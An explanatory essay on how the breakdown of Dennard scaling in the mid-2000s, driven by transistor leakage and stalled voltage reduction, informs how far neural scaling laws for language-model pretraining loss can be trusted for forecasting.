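# What the breakdown of Dennard scaling suggests about relying on neural scaling laws

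## Dennard scaling and neural scaling laws

Dennard scaling is a rule for shrinking transistors, the electrical switches in a computer chip. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. If a manufacturer reduces a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, the transistor switches faster, and a chip of the same area filled with these smaller transistors uses no more power than before. Chipmakers used the rule to build faster processors for about thirty years, until it failed in the mid-2000s.

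A neural scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of AI models. It relates a model's error to the model's size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. For language models, the error falls smoothly as these quantities grow over many orders of magnitude.

Laboratories can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they extrapolate these curves from small runs to choose its size and training data beforehand. Safety planners extrapolate them to estimate how capable future models will be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the same error measure should inform industry-wide safety standards.

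Whether the end of Dennard scaling is a useful precedent for AI depends partly on how similar Dennard scaling is to neural scaling laws. The two are less similar than their names suggest.

### How a transistor switches and what it costs

Dennard's rule concerns the MOSFET (metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor), the type that nearly all digital chips use. Current flows through a short channel of silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the insulator and makes the channel conduct. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor switches on.

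The supply voltage powers the whole circuit. In a digital circuit, a wire near the supply voltage typically stands for a 1 and a wire near zero for a 0, so the supply has to exceed the threshold by a fair margin. A larger margin lets more current through and makes the circuit faster.

Switching uses energy because the gates and wires store electric charge, and the supply has to provide that charge again in every cycle. Capacitance is the amount of charge they store per volt. One cycle draws a charge of capacitance × voltage from a supply at that voltage, which comes to an energy of capacitance × voltage². Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the power:

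power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Because the voltage is squared, lowering it reduces power more than lowering any other factor. Halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter. The formula covers only switching, not leakage current, which flows through a transistor that should be off or through its gate insulator.

### Dennard's rule

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described how to shrink a transistor using a single factor, κ. They divided the voltages and all linear dimensions, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the gate insulator, by κ. They multiplied the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, by κ.

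An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the field stays the same if both shrink by the same factor. Electrons at corresponding points then move at the same speed, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one. The threshold voltage also falls by a factor of about κ, mostly because the insulator is thinner, so the transistor still switches on properly at the lower supply voltage.

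They tested this on real devices with κ = 5, shrinking the channel length from about 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator thickness from 100 nanometres to 20. After adjusting for the factor of five in voltage and current, the electrical curves of the two devices looked much the same, and the threshold voltage had also dropped by a factor of five. The agreement was not perfect. Electron mobility was about ten percent lower in the more heavily doped silicon, and they attributed the exact match in one of their plots to luck.

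The industry later took smaller steps. A typical generation shrank lengths to 0.7 of their old value (κ ≈ 1.43), because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and so each transistor takes about half the area. The rest follows step by step:

- Capacitance grows with the area of the charged surfaces and shrinks with the distance between them. The area falls to 0.49 and the distance to 0.7, which leaves 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
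- Voltage and current each fall to 0.7.
- The time needed to switch is capacitance × voltage / current, or 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7, so the frequency can rise to 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times its old value.
- Power per transistor is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49.

Each transistor uses 49% of the old power and takes up 49% of the old area, so power density does not change. A chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, and gives off the same heat. Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

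This result depends on the supply voltage falling as the transistor shrinks. The table shows the same calculation for a generation in which the transistor shrinks and speeds up as before but the voltage stays the same.

| Relative to the previous generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Area | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
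| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power density | 1 | 2.04 |

With the voltage fixed, power density doubles in one generation and is about 17 times higher after four. The size of the increase depends partly on the clock speed designers choose. Because the voltage is higher than it would be under Dennard scaling, the clock could in principle run even faster, at roughly double the old frequency, but this would nearly triple the power density in one generation. Keeping the old frequency would still raise it by 43%.

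### Pretraining loss

The corresponding quantity for language models is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen, averaged per token.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to each token after the first, given the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. To use invented numbers, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative logarithms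 are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, so the loss is 3.38. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before would have a loss of 2.91.

Cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is then *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.38 corresponds to a perplexity of about 29, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.

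Loss also measures compression, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Pachocki treats loss as a gauge of general intelligence for this reason. But loss is not a score on any task, as Raschka notes, and it covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He adds that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

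Losses from different laboratories are also hard to compare. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), this is because developers split text into tokens differently and train and test on different data. A loss of 2.0 therefore means little unless the reader knows which text and tokenizer were used.

### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

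Kaplan was also one of the two lead researchers on the paper that made scaling laws central to the field. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed a power law in each of three inputs, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For model size it reads

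L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N

where L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions), α_N is about 0.076 and N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formulas for the number of training tokens, D, and for training compute, C, have the same shape. Their constants are D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, a petaflop/s-day being a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The compute formula assumes that the developer spends the budget in the best way.

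The exponent matters most to a forecaster because it determines how much improvement a given increase in scale produces, and that improvement is small.

| Input | Exponent | Loss after doubling the input | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 0.95 of the old value | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute (C) | 0.050 | 0.97 | about 1 million times |

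The other constants carry less meaning. N_c is the model size at which the formula gives a loss of 1, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that its value depends on the vocabulary and the tokenizer. They saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end of their data, but they said the loss would have to flatten out eventually, because their formulas predict a loss approaching zero and no model can predict human text perfectly.

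Two years later a team at DeepMind wrote that floor into the equation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes; in principle it equals the inherent unpredictability of the text. A / N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B / D^β the penalty for training it on limited data for a limited time. A and B set how large the penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

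Two of DeepMind's models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.052 and its data penalty is 0.251, for a total loss of about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, for a total of about 1.94. Both totals include 1.69 that neither a larger model nor more data can remove, so the avoidable part fell from about 0.30 to 0.25. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven points better than Gopher.

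The two papers gave conflicting advice. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's team traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all its models, which made short training runs look worse than necessary and understated what a model could gain from limited data. Its models were also mostly much smaller. Neither problem was visible in the curves, which were smooth and fitted well.

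No current frontier model follows either paper's recipe exactly. The 2022 equation has held up better than its constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of loss, while researchers, starting with Besiroglu and colleagues in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), have re-examined the fit.

### Rules, laws and trends

Dennard and his colleagues derived their design rule from physics. Readers can check each step of the derivation, and each step depends on a condition: the electric field stays constant, the threshold voltage falls with the supply voltage, and the insulator can get thinner. Engineers can ask how much longer each condition will hold.

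Unlike Dennard scaling, which was derived from a list of assumptions, a neural scaling law is a formula fitted to observed data. There are partial theories of why the formula fits, but according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law. Forecasters can therefore rely on the range over which the fit has been tested, but have much less to go on outside it. This doesn't make the fitted law more fragile than Dennard scaling, but it does make it harder to predict what would break it by causing a lasting change in slope, upward or downward.

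Dennard's rule and neural scaling laws relate an output to an input, whereas a trend relates an output to time and holds only if the input keeps growing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a trend, as was the long rise in processor speeds. Dennard's rule gives 43% more speed per generation but doesn't specify when the next generation arrives. With a new generation every two years, speed grows about 20% a year.

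The same distinction applies to AI. If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, the 2020 exponent for compute, 0.050, implies that its loss would fall by just under 7% a year, and a chart of loss against date would show steady progress. After ten years, the loss would have halved and compute would have grown a millionfold. If money, chips or electricity then ran out and compute stayed level in the eleventh year, the loss would stay level too. The trend over time would have ended, but the law would be as accurate as before, because it describes how loss changes with compute, not with time.

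A trend can also speed up, either because the input starts to grow faster or because developers find methods that get a lower loss from the same compute. The most discussed chart of late 2026 shows a trend speeding up. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This is a large break in the trend, but it doesn't establish that a scaling law changed, because the horizontal axis shows release dates. Raschka remarked that he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on that axis. Without it, an outsider cannot separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better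 methods.

Read strictly, Dennard's rule is that power density stays constant if dimensions and voltages shrink together. A chipmaker that cannot lower the voltage has not refuted the rule, but still gets the results in the right-hand column of the table above. In the mid-2000s, transistors kept shrinking, but their voltage stopped falling in step.

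## How Dennard scaling failed and what was known beforehand

Chipmakers stopped lowering the voltage because transistors had begun to leak too much current at lower voltages. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, and Dennard's rule requires a lower threshold in every generation. Dennard and his colleagues described the underlying problem in 1974, in the same paper as the rule. In 2001 Intel nevertheless projected processors running at nearly 20 GHz by about 2007, but it stopped at 3.8 GHz in 2004.

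### Why the threshold voltage stopped falling

An energy barrier separates a transistor's source from its channel, and the gate voltage raises or lowers it. When the transistor is off, the barrier is high and most electrons in the source lack the energy to cross. But heat gives electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, wrote the resulting leakage current, per unit of transistor width, as

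I_off = I_0 × e^(−V_t / (m × kT/q))

(CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all processors use.) V_t is the threshold voltage, and I_0 is the current that flows at threshold. The factor m, typically about 1.2, accounts for the gate's imperfect control of the channel. The thermal voltage, kT/q, is Boltzmann's constant k times the absolute temperature T, divided by the charge q of an electron. It is about 25 millivolts at room temperature (Kim, Austin and colleagues, 2003, *Leakage Current*). It depends only on temperature, so shrinking the transistor or lowering the supply voltage does not change it.

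Multiplying the thermal voltage by m and by the natural logarithm of 10 gives the cut in threshold voltage that raises leakage tenfold. For an ideal transistor at room temperature, with m = 1, this is 60 millivolts. The figure is higher for real transistors and rises with temperature. A higher figure means that a given threshold holds back less current, so designers have to plan for the hot case. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999), Shekhar Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, assumed 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 millivolts at 100°C.

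If a transistor has a threshold of 0.40 volts, one Dennard generation multiplies this by 0.7, lowering it to 0.28 volts, a cut of 120 millivolts. If leakage rises tenfold for each 100 millivolt cut in threshold, it rises by a factor of 10^(120/100), or about 16. A second generation lowers the threshold by 84 millivolts, to 0.196 volts. This raises leakage by another factor of about seven, to roughly 110 times its original level.

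Suppose a chip initially uses 100 watts for switching and 1 watt for leakage. Under Dennard scaling, a chip of the same area still uses 100 watts for switching in each later generation. The combined width of its transistors grows by 43% per generation, because there are about twice as many and each is 0.7 times as wide, but the supply voltage falls to 0.7 times its previous value, which cancels out the growth in width. Leakage power therefore rises as fast as the leakage current per unit of width, reaching 16 watts after one generation and about 110 watts after two, which is more than the chip uses for switching. These figures are underestimates, since thinner insulators and shorter channels also raise I_0.

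Leakage had always depended exponentially on threshold voltage, but it did little harm while thresholds were high. The conventional transistor that Dennard and colleagues scaled down in 1974 had a threshold of about 2 volts. By Taur's formula, in which each 100 millivolts of threshold reduces leakage tenfold, its thermal leakage was some twenty powers of ten below the current at threshold. At 0.4 volts, the difference is only four powers of ten. In 2003, Kim and colleagues gave typical thresholds of 450 millivolts for the 180 nm generation and 350 millivolts for the 130 nm generation that followed. (Manufacturers name generations by a nominal feature size.) By the same formula, that 100-millivolt drop increases leakage tenfold.

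Taur estimated how far the threshold voltage could fall. He wrote that on a chip with 100 million transistors, the average transistor should leak no more than a few tens of nanoamperes when off, or a few amperes across the chip. Meeting that limit required a threshold voltage of at least about 0.2 volts.

### From a fixed threshold to rising power density

A chipmaker could still lower the supply voltage while holding the threshold voltage constant, but the chip would slow down. Kim and colleagues gave the achievable frequency as proportional to (V − V_t)^1.3 / V, where V is the supply voltage and V_t is the threshold voltage. With the threshold at 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts reduces the frequency by about 31%. Shrinking the transistors by one generation would otherwise raise the frequency by 43%, but 1.43 × 0.69 is 0.99, so the slowdown cancels the gain. Taur therefore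 expected the supply voltage of fast chips to level off too, at about 1 volt.

In the earlier table, power density doubles each generation when supply voltage is fixed. Dennard reached the same result thirty-two years after his original paper, when Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) calculated in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that power density would rise fourfold over two generations at constant voltage.

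Engineers can still make transistors with lower thresholds, but they have to decide whether the extra speed is worth the extra leakage. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005) looked for the pair of supply and threshold voltages that uses the least energy at a required speed. At the optimum, leakage power is about 30% of switching power, but letting it range from 20% to 100% changes total energy by less than 10%. On this account, designers intentionally accepted the large leakage of new chips to reduce total power.

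Dennard, Cai and Kumar judged that fast chips had reached this optimum at the 90 nm generation, with supplies of about 1 to 1.2 volts. Chipmakers gave up the rule at that point, when lowering both voltages in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance.

### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

The rule also required a thinner gate insulator in each generation. The gate has to sit very close to the channel to keep control of it, and Taur put the necessary thickness of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the channel length. Electrons leak through such thin layers by quantum tunnelling, and the current grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner. Taur set the tolerable gate leakage at about 10 amperes per square centimetre of gate, which implied a minimum thickness of 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres, or only a few atoms.

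A different insulating material could remedy this problem. The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance between them, and a material with a higher dielectric constant (a "high-k" material) provides the same capacitance in a thicker layer, through which far fewer electrons tunnel. Sery, Borkar and De (2002) reported in *Life Is CMOS* that hafnium and zirconium oxides leaked a hundred to a thousand times less than silicon dioxide of the same electrical thickness. Intel adopted new gate materials for its 45 nm generation, which it announced with working prototypes in January 2007 (Intel, 2007).

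A better insulator can at most improve the gate's control and bring m closer to 1, but it cannot change the thermal voltage. At 100°C, even a perfect transistor needs 74 millivolts for each tenfold reduction in leakage. So chipmakers solved the tunnelling problem and could keep shrinking transistors, but they could not resume lowering voltages as before.

### The long period at 5 volts

The chip industry broke Dennard's rule for much of the thirty years before scaling failed. Dale Critchlow, who had been Dennard's manager at IBM, recalled in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that chipmakers shrank their transistors repeatedly over at least 15 years while holding the supply at 5 volts. They did this to stay compatible with an older family of 5-volt chips, because customers had invested heavily in parts that worked with it. When engineers began to consider 3.3 volts seriously in the mid-1980s, systems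 and marketing staff resisted.

Power rose, as expected. Horowitz and colleagues describe a first power crisis in the 1980s, when the power consumption of nMOS chips, then the dominant type, rose from about one watt to more than ten. Manufacturers ended the crisis by moving to CMOS, whose paired transistors draw significant current only while switching. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar nMOS chip, and this saving let manufacturers stay at 5 volts for four generations, as feature sizes shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5.

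Supply voltage did not start to fall roughly in step with feature size until the mid-1990s. It then stayed at about 10 volts per micrometre, falling from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to about 1.3 volts at the 130 nm generation. The industry followed Dennard's rule for voltage for less than a decade. Dennard, Cai and Kumar looked at a longer period and compared voltage with channel length, which shrank faster than the nominal feature size. They found that voltage had fallen only with the square root of channel length.

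Even in the years when chipmakers followed Dennard's rule, power density kept rising, and from the mid-1980s to 2005 it rose about thirtyfold. Horowitz and colleagues attribute most of this increase to designers who wanted more speed than the rule offers. The designers split each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. This let them double the frequency every generation instead of raising it by 43%.

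So by 2000, clock speeds had risen well beyond what the physics that originally supported the trend could explain. The industry had also been through one power crisis and emerged with a better technology. Warnings that heat would soon stop progress had been right once before, but the problem had not lasted long.

### The warnings, 1974 to 2005

Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that a transistor's behaviour below threshold did not follow their scaling rule. The voltage needed to change the current by a given factor was the same in the small device as in the large one. They considered lowering the absolute temperature by the scaling factor, which would shrink the thermal voltage by the same factor. For their factor of five, that means running a room-temperature device at about 60 kelvin (−213°C). But electrons move more easily through cold silicon, which would upset the scaling of current.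 They concluded that for devices at ordinary temperatures, "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

Dennard and his colleagues identified the right quantity and gave the right reason, but they worried about its effect on dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a charge that can leak away. They did not connect it with the power consumption of processors, where the rule eventually failed.

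Experts of the same period were also wrong about a limit. Many people thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical minimum for an insulator's thickness. Critchlow quotes Dennard as saying he heard a lot of laughter when he presented the work at a conference in 1972 and mentioned the need for an insulator 20 nanometres thick. Chipmakers eventually made insulators far thinner than 20 nanometres.

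Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) gave the next, much more specific warning in *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*. Their guidelines for the following ten years went from 2.5 volts at a channel length of 0.25 micrometres to 1 volt below 0.1 micrometres. They expected lower thresholds to raise standby power substantially relative to active power, and wrote that designers would have to trade away some performance or change their methods. In their high-speed scenario, power density rose fourfold. The guidelines ended in 2005 at a voltage close to where fast chips stopped scaling down, though the paper did not say that voltage scaling would end at 1 volt.

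*Limitation of CMOS supply-voltage scaling by MOSFET threshold-voltage variation* (Sun and Tsui, 1995) described another limit on lowering the supply voltage, caused by manufacturing variation. No two transistors have exactly the same threshold voltage, and these small differences cause large differences in speed as the supply voltage approaches the threshold.

Borkar brought the problem to a wider audience of chip designers in 1999. Intel's processors had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate, and he calculated that existing trends would take a chip from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 watts if the supply voltage stayed constant. These figures covered only switching power. He wrote that leakage had not been highly significant in the past but would become so, and projected that it would grow about fivefold per generation even if threshold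 voltages fell by a cautious 15% each time. To contain power, he still recommended lowering the supply voltage further, with the threshold voltage following, as well as restricting the size of chips.

The industry formally recorded such obstacles in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a consensus forecast looking 15 years ahead. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues counted 839 experts among its contributors. Its tables marked in red any requirement for which nobody knew a manufacturable solution. In the 1999 edition, the red cells lined up around the 100 nm generation, and its authors warned of a "red brick wall" that could block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003 because the industry was accelerating. Semiconductor Digest reported that the new edition brought the 100 nm generation forward from 2005 to 2003.

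In *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies*, Dennard, Solomon and colleagues (2001) traced the limits of scaling to tunnelling and thermal leakage and estimated them separately for several kinds of product. They concluded that scaling would end at different points for different products, because a memory chip, a phone and a fast processor tolerate very different amounts of leakage.

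By 2002, warnings included specific figures. Besides Taur's floors of 0.2 and 1 volt, Sery, Borkar and De wrote that excessive leakage below 200 nanometres made the threshold voltage non-scalable, which made it hard to keep reducing the supply voltage in the traditional way. Yet one of their charts showed the supply voltage falling to 0.6 volts around the end of the decade. In December 2002, Intel's chairman, Andrew Grove, told a conference of device engineers that leakage could limit future processors. Kim and colleagues cited his remarks a year later, when they called power consumption the major technical problem facing the industry.

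In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues observed that supply voltage had "been scaling slowly, if at all" since the 130 nm generation. In the fastest processors, the slowdown had begun one generation earlier.

### The clock speeds that did not arrive

During the same years, Intel and the roadmap projected much faster chips. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported one Intel plan, and Intel (2001) announced a bolder one six months later. *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (Route Fifty, 2001) gave another version that December. Slides by Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap, reproduce its long-term clock speeds. Slides by Rusu (2001), of Intel, contain much lower projections from the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA).

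| Date of projection | Origin | Projected clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Intel, in Bekker | 10 GHz within five to ten years, at under 1 volt |
| June 2001 | Intel | nearly 20 GHz in about 2007, at under 1 volt |
| September 2001 | SIA roadmap, in Rusu | 2.0 GHz in 2004 and 2.7 GHz in 2008, across the whole chip |
| 2001 | International roadmap, in Kahng | 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, locally on the chip |
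| December 2001 | Intel, in Route Fifty | 20 to 25 GHz by 2007 |

The figures are not fully comparable, because a signal can cycle faster within a small block of circuitry than across a whole chip. Still, Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor by the end of 2004, nearly twice the SIA figure for that year. The cautious forecast was therefore too low in 2004, while the international roadmap was far too high by 2010.

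Experience up to 2001 supported the optimists. The 1999 edition of the international roadmap had projected 2.1 GHz processors for 2001, and Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching that milestone on time.

Intel was optimistic even though it knew about the power problem. In June 2001 the company said its researchers had shown there were "no fundamental barriers" to another decade of Moore's law. In a second release that November (Intel, 2001), Gerald Marcyk, the research director Intel had also quoted in June, called power and heat the biggest issues of the decade and spoke of fundamental problems with leakage. The company warned that existing designs would eventually produce chips too hot for desktop computers. Marcyk's goal was a chip with 25 times as many transistors, running ten times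 as fast, "with no increase in power consumption".

Marcyk was asking for twice what perfect Dennard scaling could deliver. Under Dennard's rule, shrinking everything by a factor of five gives 25 times as many transistors in the same area and at the same power, but only five times the speed. Perfect scaling would also have required cutting the supply voltage from about 1.5 volts to 0.3, when Taur saw little room below 1 volt.

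With a supply of 1 volt, however, power rises about 22 times if the same share of transistors switches in each cycle. Capacitance falls to a fifth and voltage squared to 1/2.25, so each transistor uses about an eleventh of the energy per cycle. But there are 25 times as many transistors and ten times as many cycles, so power rises by a factor of 250 / 11.25. The true figure would be lower, since designers devote much of the extra area to memory, which switches less, but that difference is far too small to close the gap. Every number in the calculation was in print by early 2002.

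Intel had scheduled a chip code-named Tejas for 2005 as the next Pentium 4, but cancelled it, ending the plan for ever-faster processors. Burt (2004), in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*, reported the decision on 7 May 2004, along with the cancellation of Jayhawk, a server chip built on the same design. Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the engineers had moved to dual-core processors, and he attributed the change to how people were coming to use computers.

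Reporters suspected that Intel scrapped Tejas because of heat. The Register (2004) pointed to the power problems of Prescott, Intel's first desktop Pentium 4 of the 90 nm generation, and R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the difficulty of making high-frequency chips at 90 nm. Both presented this as an inference, not as Intel's explanation. It fits well with the account that Dennard, Cai and Kumar gave two years later, in which leakage became a significant part of total power at the 90 nm generation.

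Later in 2004 Intel cancelled its planned top-speed Pentium 4, leaving the 3.8 GHz model as its fastest. *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* (Gruener) noted that this ended 25 years in which the company's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold, or about 30% a year. Intel's projection of 20 GHz in 2007 would have required growth of about 46% a year from 2.1 GHz in 2001. It in effect extended the fastest part of the record, since that rate is close to the doubling per generation of the 1990s, which had depended on doing less work in each clock cycle as well as on smaller transistors.

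### What engineers could and could not foresee

Sources from the time mostly support the view that the industry knew the physical limits well and was unsure only whether workarounds would succeed. Specialists at IBM, Intel and Motorola described the limits in print years before the industry reached them, and in 2004 known physics was enough to explain why Prescott ran hot.

People who knew about a limit often left it out of their forecasts. Borkar counted on further voltage cuts, and Intel projected 20 GHz at under 1 volt in the same year that it named leakage as a fundamental problem. The international roadmap projected clock speeds that rose through 2016, but it also contained a "red brick wall" of cells marked red because a solution was missing. The industry would reach the projected speeds only if someone found the missing solutions. Read that way, the roadmap was consistent, but a planner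 who copied only the row of clock speeds would have lost that condition.

The date was harder to foresee than the limit, but by 1999 a careful reader could have combined the 1-volt endpoint of Davari, Dennard and Shahidi with the roadmap's wall at 100 nm and arrived at roughly 2005. This estimate was uncertain because the industry reached each generation earlier than planned, and because the stopping point depended on how much heat and leakage customers would accept. The break is hard to date even in hindsight. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltage scaling slow at 180 nm in the fastest processors and at 130 nm more generally, generations that Rusu's slides place in 1999 and 2001. Dennard, Cai and Kumar pointed to 90 nm. The Shape of Code's 2026 retrospective, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, gives 2007.

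Nobody could tell in advance which remedies would work. High-k insulators did, but they arrived later than hoped. In November 2001 Intel expected to start using elements of its new transistor design as early as 2005. Taur listed several ways to deal with thermal leakage: using transistors with different thresholds on one chip, cutting power to idle blocks, adjusting thresholds electrically and cooling the chip. Some of these were effective. In an example from Sery, Borkar and De, designers used fast, leaky transistors for only 34% of the total transistor width and still got the full 24% improvement in delay, while leakage rose about threefold instead of tenfold.

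But each such technique reduces leakage only once, and Dennard's rule requires a new reduction in every generation. A technique that cuts leakage tenfold allows the threshold to fall by 100 millivolts, which is less than the step from 0.40 to 0.28 volts. Intel said in 2001 that its depleted-substrate transistor, built in a very thin layer of silicon, leaked a hundred times less than comparable designs. Even that would have allowed only about two generations of threshold reductions. An engineer in 2001 could have worked this out without knowing which technique would succeed, and it was a reason to doubt that any of them would restore the old trend.

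Intel's June 2001 press release is a fair test of how much was predictable. The company expected to have its 45 nm generation in production in about 2007, using a new class of gate insulator. In January 2007 it had working 45 nm processors with that kind of insulator. It was also right about the size of the transistors, but it overestimated processor speed by a factor of about five.

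## Other semiconductor trends that held, slowed or stopped

Clock speed was one of several exponential trends in the chip industry, and most of the others did not break when it did. Gains in energy efficiency slowed at roughly the same time, in the early 2000s. Progress in main memory stalled around 2010, and progress in on-chip memory cells stalled around 2022. Transistor density stayed close to its long-run trend until the early 2020s, despite decades of predictions that the trend was about to end. The cost of a transistor fell more and more slowly and has begun to rise only in the newest generations.

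### Single-thread speed

Single-thread speed is how fast a processor runs a single sequence of instructions. It depends on clock speed and on how much work the processor does in each cycle, so it could keep rising after clock speeds levelled off, but more slowly. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and later estimated it was closer to 5%. A chart by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that speeds had recently fallen. According to the article, both the 5% estimate and Moore's are probably too low.

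Growth since then seems to have been modest. A reader commenting on Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) estimated that a high-end PC was about twice as fast as one bought seven years earlier, a gain of about 10% a year. That is only an anecdote, but better-known figures can also be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reported that average processor scores had fallen for the first time since records began in 2004. Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025) noted that the 2025 average covered only 41 days of results. The average also depended on which computers people happened to test.

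### What replaced rising clock speed

Chipmakers first used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the gain from n cores:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the cores can divide between them. If p is 0.9, a chip with 16 cores runs the program 6.4 times as fast as one core. With 32 cores the speedup is only 7.8, and it stays below 10 however many cores are added. Doubling the clock speed of the 16-core chip would in principle have raised the speedup to 12.8, without anyone rewriting the program.

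Power is a second constraint. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, a chip of the same size uses about 40% more power with each generation of smaller transistors. If the chip's power is capped, only about 70% of its transistors can switch at full speed at once after one generation, and only about half after two. Engineers call the rest dark silicon.

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2011) combined models of transistors, cores and parallel programs to estimate how much power limits would constrain multicore chips. They calculated that 21% of a chip would have to stay off at the 22 nm generation and more than half at 8 nm. Over five generations they expected an average speedup of 7.9 times, compared with 32 times if performance doubled every generation.

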